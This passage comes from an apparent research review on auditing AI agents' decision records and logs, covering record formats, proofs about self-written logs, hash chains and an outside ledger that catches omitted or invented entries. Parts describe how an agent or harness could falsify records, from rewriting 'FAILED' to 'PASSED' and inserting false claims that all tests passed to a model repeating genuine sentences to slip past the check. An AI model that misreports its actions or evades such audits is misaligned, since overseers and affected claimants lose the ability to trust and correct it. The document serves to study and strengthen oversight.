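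The removal test supports each of the ten questions but cannot show that ten are enough, as Brandes acknowledges. He also wrote them with his own record format in mind, and he has not tested with readers whether the answers help. A plausible addition is a question about the options the decider passed over. *Brain API* (2026), which describes software for controlling what agents may do, tests records against six questions an auditor might ask, two of them about alternatives. On average, all six could be answered from the system's own records, and two from an ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests. The system's builders chose the questions, so the score is little evidence about other systems, but the questions about alternatives are good ones. For example, the storm agent could have asked the homeowner about damage next door or passed the claim to a handler. A court may well want to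 know whether a public agency considered such alternatives, as the Supreme Court did in the DACA case.

A decision record also depends on the log it cites. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists the minimum contents of that log. For each run, the log should include an identifier, the task, the versions of the model and its configuration, and a reference to the starting state. For each step, it should include the actor, its inputs, the intended action, the tool request and response, the resulting state, and the outcome of any check.

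Jarmak requires records to separate observations from interpretations. For example, a weather service's reply of "55 km/h, station 19 km away" is an observation, while the model's conclusion from it, "no storm at the house", is an interpretation. If the harness stores both as ordinary messages, a later reader can mistake the conclusion for a measurement. References must also be stable, because a record that cites "the current policy terms" will point to different text after the next revision. Jarmak wrote these requirements for engineers investigating failed coding runs and describes the practitioner evidence for them as anecdotal.

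### What software can check

Brandes distinguishes four properties that people often confuse. Conformance covers what software can establish from the record itself, such as whether the required fields exist and agree with each other. Adequacy means that the answers contain enough detail for a reader to use the record for all four of its purposes. Fidelity means that the record's account of the decision is true, including when the record was written. The merits concern whether the decision was right. He calls a record sufficient if it has adequacy and fidelity, so a sufficient record may document a bad decision. Adequacy mostly requires conformance, but conformance never guarantees adequacy.

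To find out how much software can contribute, he used the Disposition Record Kernel, a format he had written earlier. It is a JSON Schema, which defines in machine-readable form the fields a file must have and the type of value in each. The first of four checks validates the record against this schema. The others check that it has the fields its kind of decision needs, that no answers are blank, and that nothing is contradictory, such as evidence dated after the decision or a record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

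Brandes then wrote records of three invented decisions, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a clinical-trial registry. He made 164 variants of these records, each with one defect, a method that software engineers call a mutation study.

| Defect in the variant | Variants | Caught by schema validation | Caught by the check written for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is gone | 51 | 51 | 51 |
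| A field that answers one of the ten questions is empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field needed for that kind of decision is gone | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other or don't connect | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Schema validation caught all 51 deletions of required sections and none of the other 113 defects. Brandes wrote the format, the synthetic records and the checks, and he chose the other 113 defects so that the schema would accept them. He points out that the total of 51 out of 164 therefore doesn't indicate how many faults validation would find in real records.

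In a simpler and more informative test, Brandes emptied everything in each record that the schema allows to be empty. The result still passed validation, although all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. It had identifiers, dates and terms from fixed lists, but no claim, rule, scope or route for objections. This record was synthetic too, but one example is enough to prove that a valid record can leave out nearly everything a reader needs. An insurer could truthfully report that every refusal in March had a valid decision record even if none of the records gave a reason.

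A check for blank fields would catch that record, but not a vague one. The five example records distributed with the format passed all four checks, but Brandes read them and judged them inadequate. They came from a template, so the records for a dispute over a label and for the admission of a piece of software described the route of challenge in identical words. Another example applied a rule that depends on when a clinical trial began enrolling patients, but listed no evidence of that date.

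### A false record and a wrong decision

Brandes constructed two more records to show the limits of all four checks. In the invented label case, three people had classified a product description. One disagreed with the other two, and a model suggested the minority label. Brandes rewrote the record to say that everyone agreed. The false version passed every check and is specific enough to satisfy a reader. To expose it, a reviewer would need a source that the decision-maker did not write, such as the labelling platform's log.

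The other record is truthful, but the decision in it is wrong. Under its rule, a change to a trial's main outcome is material if it came after enrolment began. This change came before the study started, but the system marked it as material. According to the record, the system had retrieved the study's start date but never checked whether the change came before or after it. Like the first, this record passed every check. This time, a reader who applies the rule to the listed dates gets a different result and can send an objection to the address in the record.

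The answers in the storm table work the same way. A reader who follows the citation to the storm clause will find the presumption in its second half, see that the agent never applied it, and be able to object.

False records are a greater worry with agents. An official with no good reason for a decision may leave the field blank or write a stock phrase, and a reader can spot either. A language model can easily fill the field with something specific and plausible, for example that the land between the station and the house is flat, even if nothing in the run concerned the terrain. The invented detail would make the record look more adequate. To reduce this risk, the harness could copy the stations, distances and readings straight from the log, and enter "no reason recorded" where the run contains none.

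### A format for agents' reasoning

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format designed for agents. Its main rule is that a system may not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a record with a verdict. The record contains a claim, the premises and evidence for it, the assumption that connects them to the conclusion, possible objections, and whatever is missing. The verdict can be to accept, qualify, reject or defer the claim.

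Chang and Chang illustrate their format with a boat rescue during a flood. A prediction model gives the short northern channel a success value of 0.92, but other scores in the same entry show that the situation is unlike those the model can reliably predict. The system defers the plan and records that it needs a current observation of the channel. A drone then finds an obstruction. The system keeps the original record, adds a revised one that rejects the route, and sends the boat another way. Chang and Chang made up the numbers and report no test of whether the format improves decisions.

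TRACE might have stopped the storm refusal by requiring the agent to write down its assumption that the wind at the house was the same as the wind 19 kilometres away. The agent had no evidence for this and no reading from the site, so the right verdict would have been to defer, and the harness would have held the letter back. This depends on the model identifying that it was making an assumption.

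The homeowner would get less from a TRACE record than from the ten answers. Brandes notes that the format has no field for how long a result holds, what it does not establish, or where to challenge it, and that it keeps authority outside the record. Chang and Chang separate authority deliberately. In their design, the verdict covers only whether the evidence supports the claim. The system that reads the verdict decides under its own policy whether to act, then adds its action to the record. This makes sense within software, where a cautious system may need to hold back when another would go ahead. But someone who wants to dispute the action needs to know who had the power to take it and where to complain.

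Chang and Chang acknowledge that the format's checks verify "field consistency, not field truth", so a system that makes up its evidence can pass all of them.

### Formulaic answers

One objection to fuller records is that people who must fill in more fields will write more stock phrases. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, not necessarily AI agents. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the change positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people who changed information in bulk to fit their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

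The survey supports the worry about manipulation more directly than the worry about stock phrases. The best evidence on stock phrases is in Brandes's own paper, which gives template examples and describes a real platform statement, one of 25 he examined, that had only the French word for "empty" in a required field.

Brandes concedes that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer." He proposes testing whether a decision record is true by comparing it with records that the decider does not write. People would read the record to judge whether it is specific enough, and software can help by flagging identical text across many records. He would reserve decision records for results that outsiders will rely on and might read too broadly.

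The comparison with outside records is the strongest part of this reply. Searching for identical text will work less well with agents, because a language model can phrase the same empty answer differently each time. Human readers could still recognise it, but an insurer with thousands of refusals could afford to have them read only a sample. Asking for facts instead of prose wherever possible would help. "We took all available weather data into account" fits any refusal, whereas a field for the distance between the station and the house requires a number that anyone with a map can check.

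## What a log can prove when the audited party wrote it

An auditor can check the distance from the weather station to the house against a map, which the insurer did not draw. Most entries in an agent's event log have no such outside check. Because the insurer controls the harness that writes the log, the auditor usually has to rely on the insurer's own account. Nian and colleagues set out what such an account must contain to be auditable. Zhao, one of their co-authors, later proved that an auditor cannot establish some conclusions from it, however good it looks.

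### Five properties and one missing field

According to Nian and colleagues, a complete audit finding identifies an action, its context, whether the action complied with a policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each of these five parts requires a different property of the record.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | How the storm log could fail |
|---|---|---|
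| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It lists the weather queries without the stations or replies |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It omits the switch to a second station |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | It gives the wind speed but not the station's distance |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent but not whose instructions it followed |
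| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Employees can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by coverage rate and fidelity, because a log can list every action without enough detail to reconstruct any of them. The storm run had five relevant actions: two weather queries, the approval check, the database entry and the letter. A log that lists all five has a coverage rate of 1. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each action and the log keeps only one of them, the tool's name, its fidelity is 0.25.

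A log can also fail because it lacks one field. Suppose the insurer's policy lets the agent refuse a storm claim only on a reading below 62 kilometres an hour from a station within 5 kilometres of the house. The log records every query, reply and wind speed, but not the distance. Nian and colleagues prove that such a policy is undecidable from such a log. A verdict requires every field the policy refers to, so an auditor cannot reach one without the distance, even by pooling the fields from all the relevant entries. More entries in the same format would not help. The researchers concede that the result is not deep, but it means that whoever designs the log format decides, before any dispute, which rules anyone can check later.

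The proposition is slightly too strict, because it treats compliance and violation alike. An auditor needs every field to show that a refusal complied with the policy, but may need only one to show that it broke the policy. If the log had kept the distance and dropped the wind speed, the auditor could still tell from the 19 kilometres that the refusal was a violation.

A more serious problem with the coverage rate is that the auditor needs the total number of relevant actions to calculate it, and a count from the log would omit any unrecorded actions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for phases of a run, where a missing approval phase can mean either that nobody gave approval or that nobody recorded it.

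### Making a claim that records can settle

Zhao starts from a rule that auditors already follow. Before they agree to check a statement, they ask whether there are suitable criteria to judge it by and whether they can obtain the evidence. The example is a firm that states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. Nobody can test that sentence, because it leaves open what counts as approval, which period it covers and which records would settle it. Zhao rewrites it by fixing four elements:

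- The policy is P-7, version 3. Every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant, which is a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out.
- The actions are the emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026.
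- The records are the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.
- The decision rule allows three verdicts: contradicted, supported and undecidable.

As with the insurer's March refusals, one authenticated breach contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if the records are complete and show that every email complied. In any other case, it is undecidable. Zhao adds that a breach consisting of an absence, such as a missing grant, can be established only if the log that should hold the grant is complete for the relevant period.

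This version is narrower than the firm's public statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows one approval for a whole batch. Zhao therefore advises operators to write each claim in this form before publishing it, and to keep the completed worksheet with the claim.

Zhao then works through five states of the evidence, all invented for teaching. In the first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows an approval step and permission to email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

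On 4 March the server logged a user's approval of a grant, and the agent's log lists the same grant. Four seconds after the approval, the gateway delivered an attachment with the matching hash to the matching recipient. The three records agree, so that email complied. The claim as a whole remains open because it covers every email in the month.

The third state concerns the email that the agent sent with an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The email has a chat confirmation but no matching grant, and the gateway logged its delivery. If the server's log is complete, the email broke P-7 and contradicts the claim.

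For another email, the agent's log records no grant and lacks the identifier needed to match its entry to those in the other systems. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable. Zhao treats the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict.

In the last state, the agent's log has valid signatures, passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the extra email, but this state is also undecidable because nobody can tell who sent that email.

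The press email and the unlogged email show that a firm can have an incentive to keep worse records. For both emails, the gateway and the server recorded a delivery from the agent's account but no grant. Only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent the press email. If the harness had dropped that entry, the verdict would have changed from contradicted to undecidable, which would have been better for the firm. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each email. The paper raises only as a topic for discussion who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show what happened. The operator is the natural candidate, since it chose what to log.

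### Why one exception is enough and a clean log is not

In the model used for the proofs, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records, may sign them, and may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record what passes through them. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

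Suppose March has two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in each. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This result is Zhao's lemma, and the argument above is its full proof.

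Refuting the claim is easier. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The email was sent, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions. It had no grant, because the log would have included one. The claim is therefore false in every history that fits these records, whatever other records are found or lost.

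To support the claim that every email had a grant, the auditor must rule out every history with a hidden violation. Zhao's corollary on coverage shows why the agent's log cannot do this. If we start with any history in which the claim is true and add an email without a grant, the agent can omit that email from its log. If no independent record changes either, the auditor reads exactly the same records as before, but the claim is now false. By the lemma, the auditor therefore cannot conclude "supported". The auditor needs a record that the extra email would have changed, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass. The gateway log is not enough if the agent can also reach a webmail site and send email without using the gateway.

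Suppose an insurer says that a claims handler approves every refusal above 5,000 euros. Its harness log might list forty refusals with forty approvals, but an auditor could not rule out another refusal missing from the log. If the intake system numbers every incoming claim and the bank records every payment, the auditor could check for omissions, because any large claim that is neither paid nor pending should appear in the log as a refusal.

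The model assumes that the audited party invents nothing, which is generous because agents sometimes report actions they never took. Dropping this assumption would not make the self-written log more useful. It would allow more possible histories, making it harder to contradict a claim from the log and no easier to support one. The assumption that the other writers are independent matters more. In the email case, the gateway and the server belong to the same firm as the agent, although other teams run them. That may satisfy an internal auditor, but someone suing the firm could reasonably doubt that its IT department is outside its control.

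### What a hash chain protects

Operators often offer a tamper-evident log as proof that their records are reliable. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is the storm log as a chain, with invented four-character hashes in place of the much longer real ones:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
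| 1 | Nearest station: no data | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Second station: 55 km/h | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Refusal letter sent | b402 | 19fa |

If an employee changes 55 to 35, the hash of entry 2 changes to, say, e6d3. Entry 3 still contains b402, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. But someone who controls the whole log can write e6d3 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which makes the chain consistent again. An outsider can detect this only if they kept a copy, called a checkpoint, of the old final hash, 19fa.

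| What happens to the log | Chain checked alone | Chain checked against an outsider's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| An employee changes 55 to 35 and nothing else | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The insurer changes 55 to 35 and recalculates later hashes | Passes | Mismatch |
| The insurer deletes entry 3 | Passes | Mismatch |
| The harness never writes entry 1 | Passes | Passes |

Signatures do not change the last row. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes signing a record as attaching a mark that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The mark shows that the signer committed to the record, but it does not show that the action happened. An insurer with its own key can sign a rewritten chain as easily as the original. Its signature is still useful to an auditor, because the insurer cannot later deny having signed the version it handed over. Nian and colleagues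 put signed logs at the top of a four-level scale of integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected logs, but add that signing a log later cannot show that nobody altered it before it was signed.

Long before AI agents, Schneier and Kelsey designed a chained log for devices that an attacker might take over, such as electronic wallets, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The log protects entries written before the takeover, but they note that afterwards the attacker can make the machine write anything. When an agent's operator is audited, the operator may have controlled the log from the first entry, which would leave no earlier entries to protect.

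In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach address this harder case, in which an untrusted party is the log's only author and signer. They conclude that tampering is detected only if outsiders regularly collect checkpoints and check them. Their tree-shaped structure also reduces the data these checks require. It needs 3 kilobytes to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, while a simple hash chain may need an 800-megabyte trace.

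Cost no longer justifies leaving agents' logs without tamper detection either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes checkpoints of an agent's log on a public blockchain for about $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals, since the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

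Zhao's corollary on integrity proves this limit. An email that the agent omits never enters the hash chain, so its absence changes no hash, signature or checkpoint. The two histories of March therefore still look the same, and the lemma applies. Dai and colleagues tested this by injecting omissions and fabrications into a harness's own log, and a hash chain detected none of them.

Several designs try to prevent missing entries at the moment of the action. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a log is complete "by construction" if no effect can occur before its entry exists. A mail gateway that sends each letter only after logging it would meet this condition, at least for letters. Instructing the agent to log its own actions would not, because the agent could still act without logging.

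*HANSARD* (2026) proposes witnesses, separate from the agent, that record and number every event at points such as tool calls. If a witness's entries run 41, 42, 44, the auditor knows that entry 43 is missing. The auditor must still assume that the agent did not act through channels that no witness watches.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt. The weather service would then sign receipts for both queries, including the one that returned nothing. But the party that stores the receipts could hand over only ten of twenty, and all ten would pass verification. Figuera also admits that services have no reason yet to issue receipts, and that none do. In the storm case, the agent called no service when it treated 19 kilometres as close enough, so the weakest step in the refusal would leave no receipt.

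### What a click on "approve" shows

Zhao's remaining corollary concerns authorisation. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each email, including its recipient and attachment, and only the agent's interface recorded the approval. The records could be the same even if nobody had approved anything, so by the lemma they cannot support the claim that the email was authorised. The same holds if an independent record shows an approval but omits the recipient, because the person may have approved a different one. P-7 therefore requires a grant that names both the recipient and the attachment. Under the AIMS draft on agent permissions, a confirmation in the agent's interface likewise does not count as authorisation by itself.

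In Zhao's model, a valid grant shows that the account's holder approved a particular email, but not what that person understood. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how far approval and understanding can diverge. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

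Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 960 decisions on requests like this. Half of the requests broke the user's rule. With a conventional prompt, which describes only the next action, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests and answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly. Another group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. They approved 32.5% of the forbidden requests and took more than twice as long.

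The study was exploratory and the volunteers had nothing at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to claims handlers. It probably overstates how well real reviewers would do in one respect, because half the requests were bad, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert, while a handler might see one bad refusal in a hundred. An approval log that recorded only the click would look the same for both groups.

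Observations of daily use fit this result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described approving actions without necessarily thinking about the content. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that review can become habitual. The figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests were probably harmless and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces manual review.

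A click also doesn't show that the person could have stopped the action. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log of actions, times and permissions cannot establish whether they could, however well protected it is, because it doesn't record whether someone had the authority to intervene and enough time to use it. Like the proposition on missing fields, this is almost true by definition. Janssen concedes that the claim would be trivial if logs in use already held this information, and plans to test expert panels with different kinds of record, but has no results yet.

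Better approval records can still narrow the question. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format stores who approved, when, and the prompt that person saw. If the prompt for a storm refusal gave the 55 but not the distance, a reviewer would know that the handler could not have questioned the distance from the prompt alone. If the prompt included the distance, the reviewer would know only that the handler could have read it.

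### Objections and a missing test

Zhao answers three objections. One is that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough. Zhao correctly replies, using the corollary on integrity, that the log cannot show what nobody recorded. Another objection is that the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act is sufficient. Zhao replies, also correctly, that Article 12 requires recording but does not name the records or writers that would settle a claim.

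The remaining objection is that a person should approve every action individually. Zhao answers that constant prompts may encourage people to trust the software too readily, and correctly adds that an auditor can still check a grant covering a defined batch. But nobody has shown that people read one long list more carefully than twenty short prompts, and a mistake in a batch affects every item in it.

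Neither group has tried its method on a working system from start to finish. Nian and colleagues tested separate parts with tools they had built themselves, and have not produced a full audit verdict for any deployed agent. Zhao says the claim-checking method is untested. The test Zhao describes involves planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields, entries or the independent log, signing the trimmed version again, and counting the correct and false verdicts. The proofs do not depend on such a test, but it is needed to show whether the method is useful. If auditors of real firms can rarely obtain an independent log, most of their verdicts will be "undecidable", which will not help the person whose claim the agent refused.

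## Can a reader check an agent's record?

Zhao proved that an auditor who reads only the audited party's log can never rule out a missing entry. The proofs leave open how much a careful reader notices in practice, and whether an outside record works on real software. Dai and colleagues tested both in *Hearsay*, using coding agents that repair faulty programs.

### Fourteen faulty programs and three examiners

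The study ran five open-source harnesses on fourteen programs, each with a fault that made a test fail. Eight of the programs recreate failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that should change nothing but still writes data. The other six come from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each run could last at most seven minutes.

The researchers ran each task twice on each harness with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, for a total of 140 runs. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro. A later set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses, and the researchers fixed their rules and predictions for this set in advance.

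Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then examined the records. For each run, the examiner received the harness's record and, from the benchmark, the failing test's output before the run and the final changes to the code. It had to name the fault, state whether the agent had fixed it, and cite passages as evidence, classifying each passage as corroborated or as the agent's own narration.

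A program classified the same passages by their position in the files, regardless of the examiner's judgment. In one record, a command's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the model then wrote that all checks passed. The program classified the output as corroborated and the model's message as narration. Human volunteers agreed with the program's classifications on 82 of 100 sampled passages.

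| Reader | Named the fault from the record | Named it from the final code alone | Called its evidence corroborated | Corroborated under the rules | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 17% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 14% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 3% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 37% | 10% |

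The model figures are for the runs that Claude drove. The record clearly helped the examiners find the fault. With only the two benchmark documents, Claude named it in 64% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%. The exact rates are less certain because the three models that graded the answers differed in strictness. The strictest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also an examiner and would have given Claude 72% instead of 91%. Claude was also examining its own model's runs, but it still named the fault in 83% of the DeepSeek runs and 88% of the GPT-5.5 runs.

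The examiners were much worse at judging their own evidence. They overstated the corroborated share by 18 points (Claude), 46 points (DeepSeek) and 55 points (Gemini). The researchers predicted that Claude would also overstate it on the GPT-5.5 runs, and it did, by 30 points.

Even the corrected shares are too high, because the harness also wrote the tool outputs into the record. Only 16 to 22% of the cited passages came from the two documents that the harness had not written. An examiner of the storm claim could make the same mistake by citing the logged "55 km/h" as the weather service's evidence, when it is the harness's note of the service's reply.

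### Altered records

To test whether readers notice a false record, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records from the Claude runs and used a script to make one change in each copy. The script deleted a message in 46 copies, added an invented one in 41, and rewrote one in 28, for instance by changing "FAILED" to "PASSED". They refined the script until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

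Claude was the best reader of single copies. It flagged about half of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini caught far more alterations but also flagged 42% of the clean copies, so its flags were of little use to an auditor. A human panel, with three volunteers judging each copy by majority vote, caught 37% of the alterations and flagged 10% of the clean copies. Professional auditors might do better than unpaid volunteers, but the panel missed 21 of the 28 rewrites even though the script had left contradictory error details in place.

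Half of the copies in this test contained an alteration, which is far more than most auditors would expect. If one record in a hundred were altered and error rates stayed the same, Claude would raise about ten false alarms for every alteration it caught, the panel about 26, and Gemini nearly 50.

A harness can also falsify its record during the run. The researchers modified the aider harness to do this on 28 runs. On 14 runs, it omitted the model's first reply from the record. On the other 14, it added a paragraph that the model had not produced, stating that the agent had rerun every test and all had passed. The harness's own hash chain passed verification on all 28 runs.

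The invented paragraph described a test run, but the record contained no output from one. When the researchers asked Claude what had happened in the runs with this paragraph, it cited the paragraph as the agent's report all 14 times. But it flagged the paragraph every time they asked whether the record was faithful. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask it directly whether the logs are accurate.

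Asking the models directly did not help them detect omissions. Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. A stronger model may get better at spotting invented content, but a clean deletion leaves no trace in the record for it to find.

### Gaps that nobody planted

The harness SWE-agent left entries out of its records without any tampering. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model sent it 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, from 19 of the 28 runs, are missing from the saved records. SWE-agent rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model had sent several at once, and another 14 because they contained a setting it does not accept. The other two remain unexplained. SWE-agent returned error messages to the model for the rejected calls, but its record contains neither the calls nor the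 messages.

Discarding failed attempts is probably an ordinary design choice, and the study makes no claim about intent. Discarding them still leaves a reviewer in the same position as in Nian and colleagues' blocked-email example, where the log contains only the attempt that went through. Suppose the storm agent had first tried to pass the claim to a handler, in a form the harness rejected, and had then refused the claim. A harness that discards failed attempts would keep no record of the attempt to pass it on.

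The size of the gap also depended on the model. Under a slightly stricter count, the same version of SWE-agent left 4 misleading records out of 28 with Claude, 12 with DeepSeek and 15 with GPT-5.5. An insurer that switches models could lose more of its record even if the harness stays the same.

Dai and colleagues' audit of sixteen frameworks suggests that the usual software would not reveal such a gap. They read the source code of open-source coding harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and placed each on a five-step scale. Fourteen are on the lowest step because they keep no durable record, or keep one but rewrite or delete it in normal operation. Aider and DeepSeek's harness keep a record that they only add to. None reaches the third step, which requires a second writer outside the harness and a comparison of the two accounts.

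Models scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. In the audit's main grid, a second model, from another company, also found no framework with a record that an outsider could check. People then judged the 31 verdicts on which the two models disagreed. Only one of these was about whether an outsider could check the record, and the people ruled that aider's record fails that test. In a separate sample of 33 verdicts on other properties, people agreed with the first model 79% of the time, just under the 80% minimum the researchers had set. For the other fifteen frameworks, the finding that outsiders can't check the record therefore rests on the models' reading alone. The audit also left out closed products such as Claude Code, and it could not detect a logging system that a company builds around its harness.

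### A ledger outside the harness

Whatever a harness writes in its own record, it has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues log both activities separately from the harness. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy, which copies each request and reply. Another program logs every process that starts, whether it succeeded, and every file that changes. These entries form a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot edit, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

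Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. The *query* searches the record for each message in the ledger, and any missing from the record are omissions. The *reverse check* searches the ledger for each message in the record, and any missing from the ledger are inventions or rewrites. If the storm agent's harness left the request to the nearest weather station out of its record, the query would find the omission, because the model's request passed through the proxy before it reached the harness.

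Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules to divide it into messages, and some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. The researchers tested the two checks under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Test | Falsehoods found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that aider falsified as they happened | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the Claude runs, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not comparable |
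| Altered copies from the DeepSeek runs, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without the later exemptions |
| Altered copies from the GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers added some exemptions after seeing the records of the DeepSeek runs, so the false-alarm rate on those runs is not a fair measurement. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these alarms concerned a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy.

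The GPT-5.5 runs give the best evidence, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit them. The reverse check raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. The rules flagged all 199 clean records from two of the tests when the researchers compared each with the ledger of an unrelated run, so they were not simply too lax. The query reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean records, and every gap was a tool call that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

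The last row of the table depends on a correction. The researchers' registered scoring script misread one harness's exported database and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. With the export decoded, the same query found all 8. Under the original script, the total would be 47 of 56.

The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the run, and all passed because the reverse check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. After the first 50 records, they wrote a one-line repair that limits such repeats, and it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. However, the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

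The benefit comes from the mechanical comparison. Giving the ledger to the examiners helped very little, changing their success at naming the fault by about two points or less. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a ledger can prove that the model produced those words but not that they are true.

### What the ledger misses

A harness can mislead both the model and the reader by changing a test result before it reaches the model or the record. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to turn a failing test result into a passing one, and the proxy logged the false result as genuine traffic. But the operating system had recorded the test process's real exit code. Comparing the logged result with that code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and produced no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness did not alter results.

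The fault remained in two of the 11 runs. Claude correctly reported this when it had only the record. When it also received the ledger, it changed both answers to incorrect ones because the ledger repeated the lie.

The reverse check does not cover the prompts that a harness writes. If an insurer's record contained an invented instruction to treat customers generously, the check would not catch it. An auditor should compare the prompt by hand with the request the proxy logged, since a prompt can be the best evidence of pretext.

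The checks also cover a run's last tool output poorly. If the storm run ended with the mail gateway answering that it could not deliver the letter, the harness could change this to "delivered" and the model traffic would not show the change, though the gateway's own log would. The checks are also weak for very short messages, such as a "no data" reply that the nearest station might send, because the ledger's writer does not prepare text of fewer than 20 characters for comparison.

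The largest assumption is that the operator who runs the ledger is honest. An insurer in a dispute could rewrite both the ledger and the record, leaving the model provider's stored copy as the only outside evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The researchers asked for the 708 copies within a day, but a homeowner's lawyer would probably ask much later.

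### Speed, storage and lost logs

The second writer needs few resources. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the proxy delayed a model call by about one millisecond. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks, though their version stored 2.78 times as much because it saved a new copy each time a harness rewrote its file.

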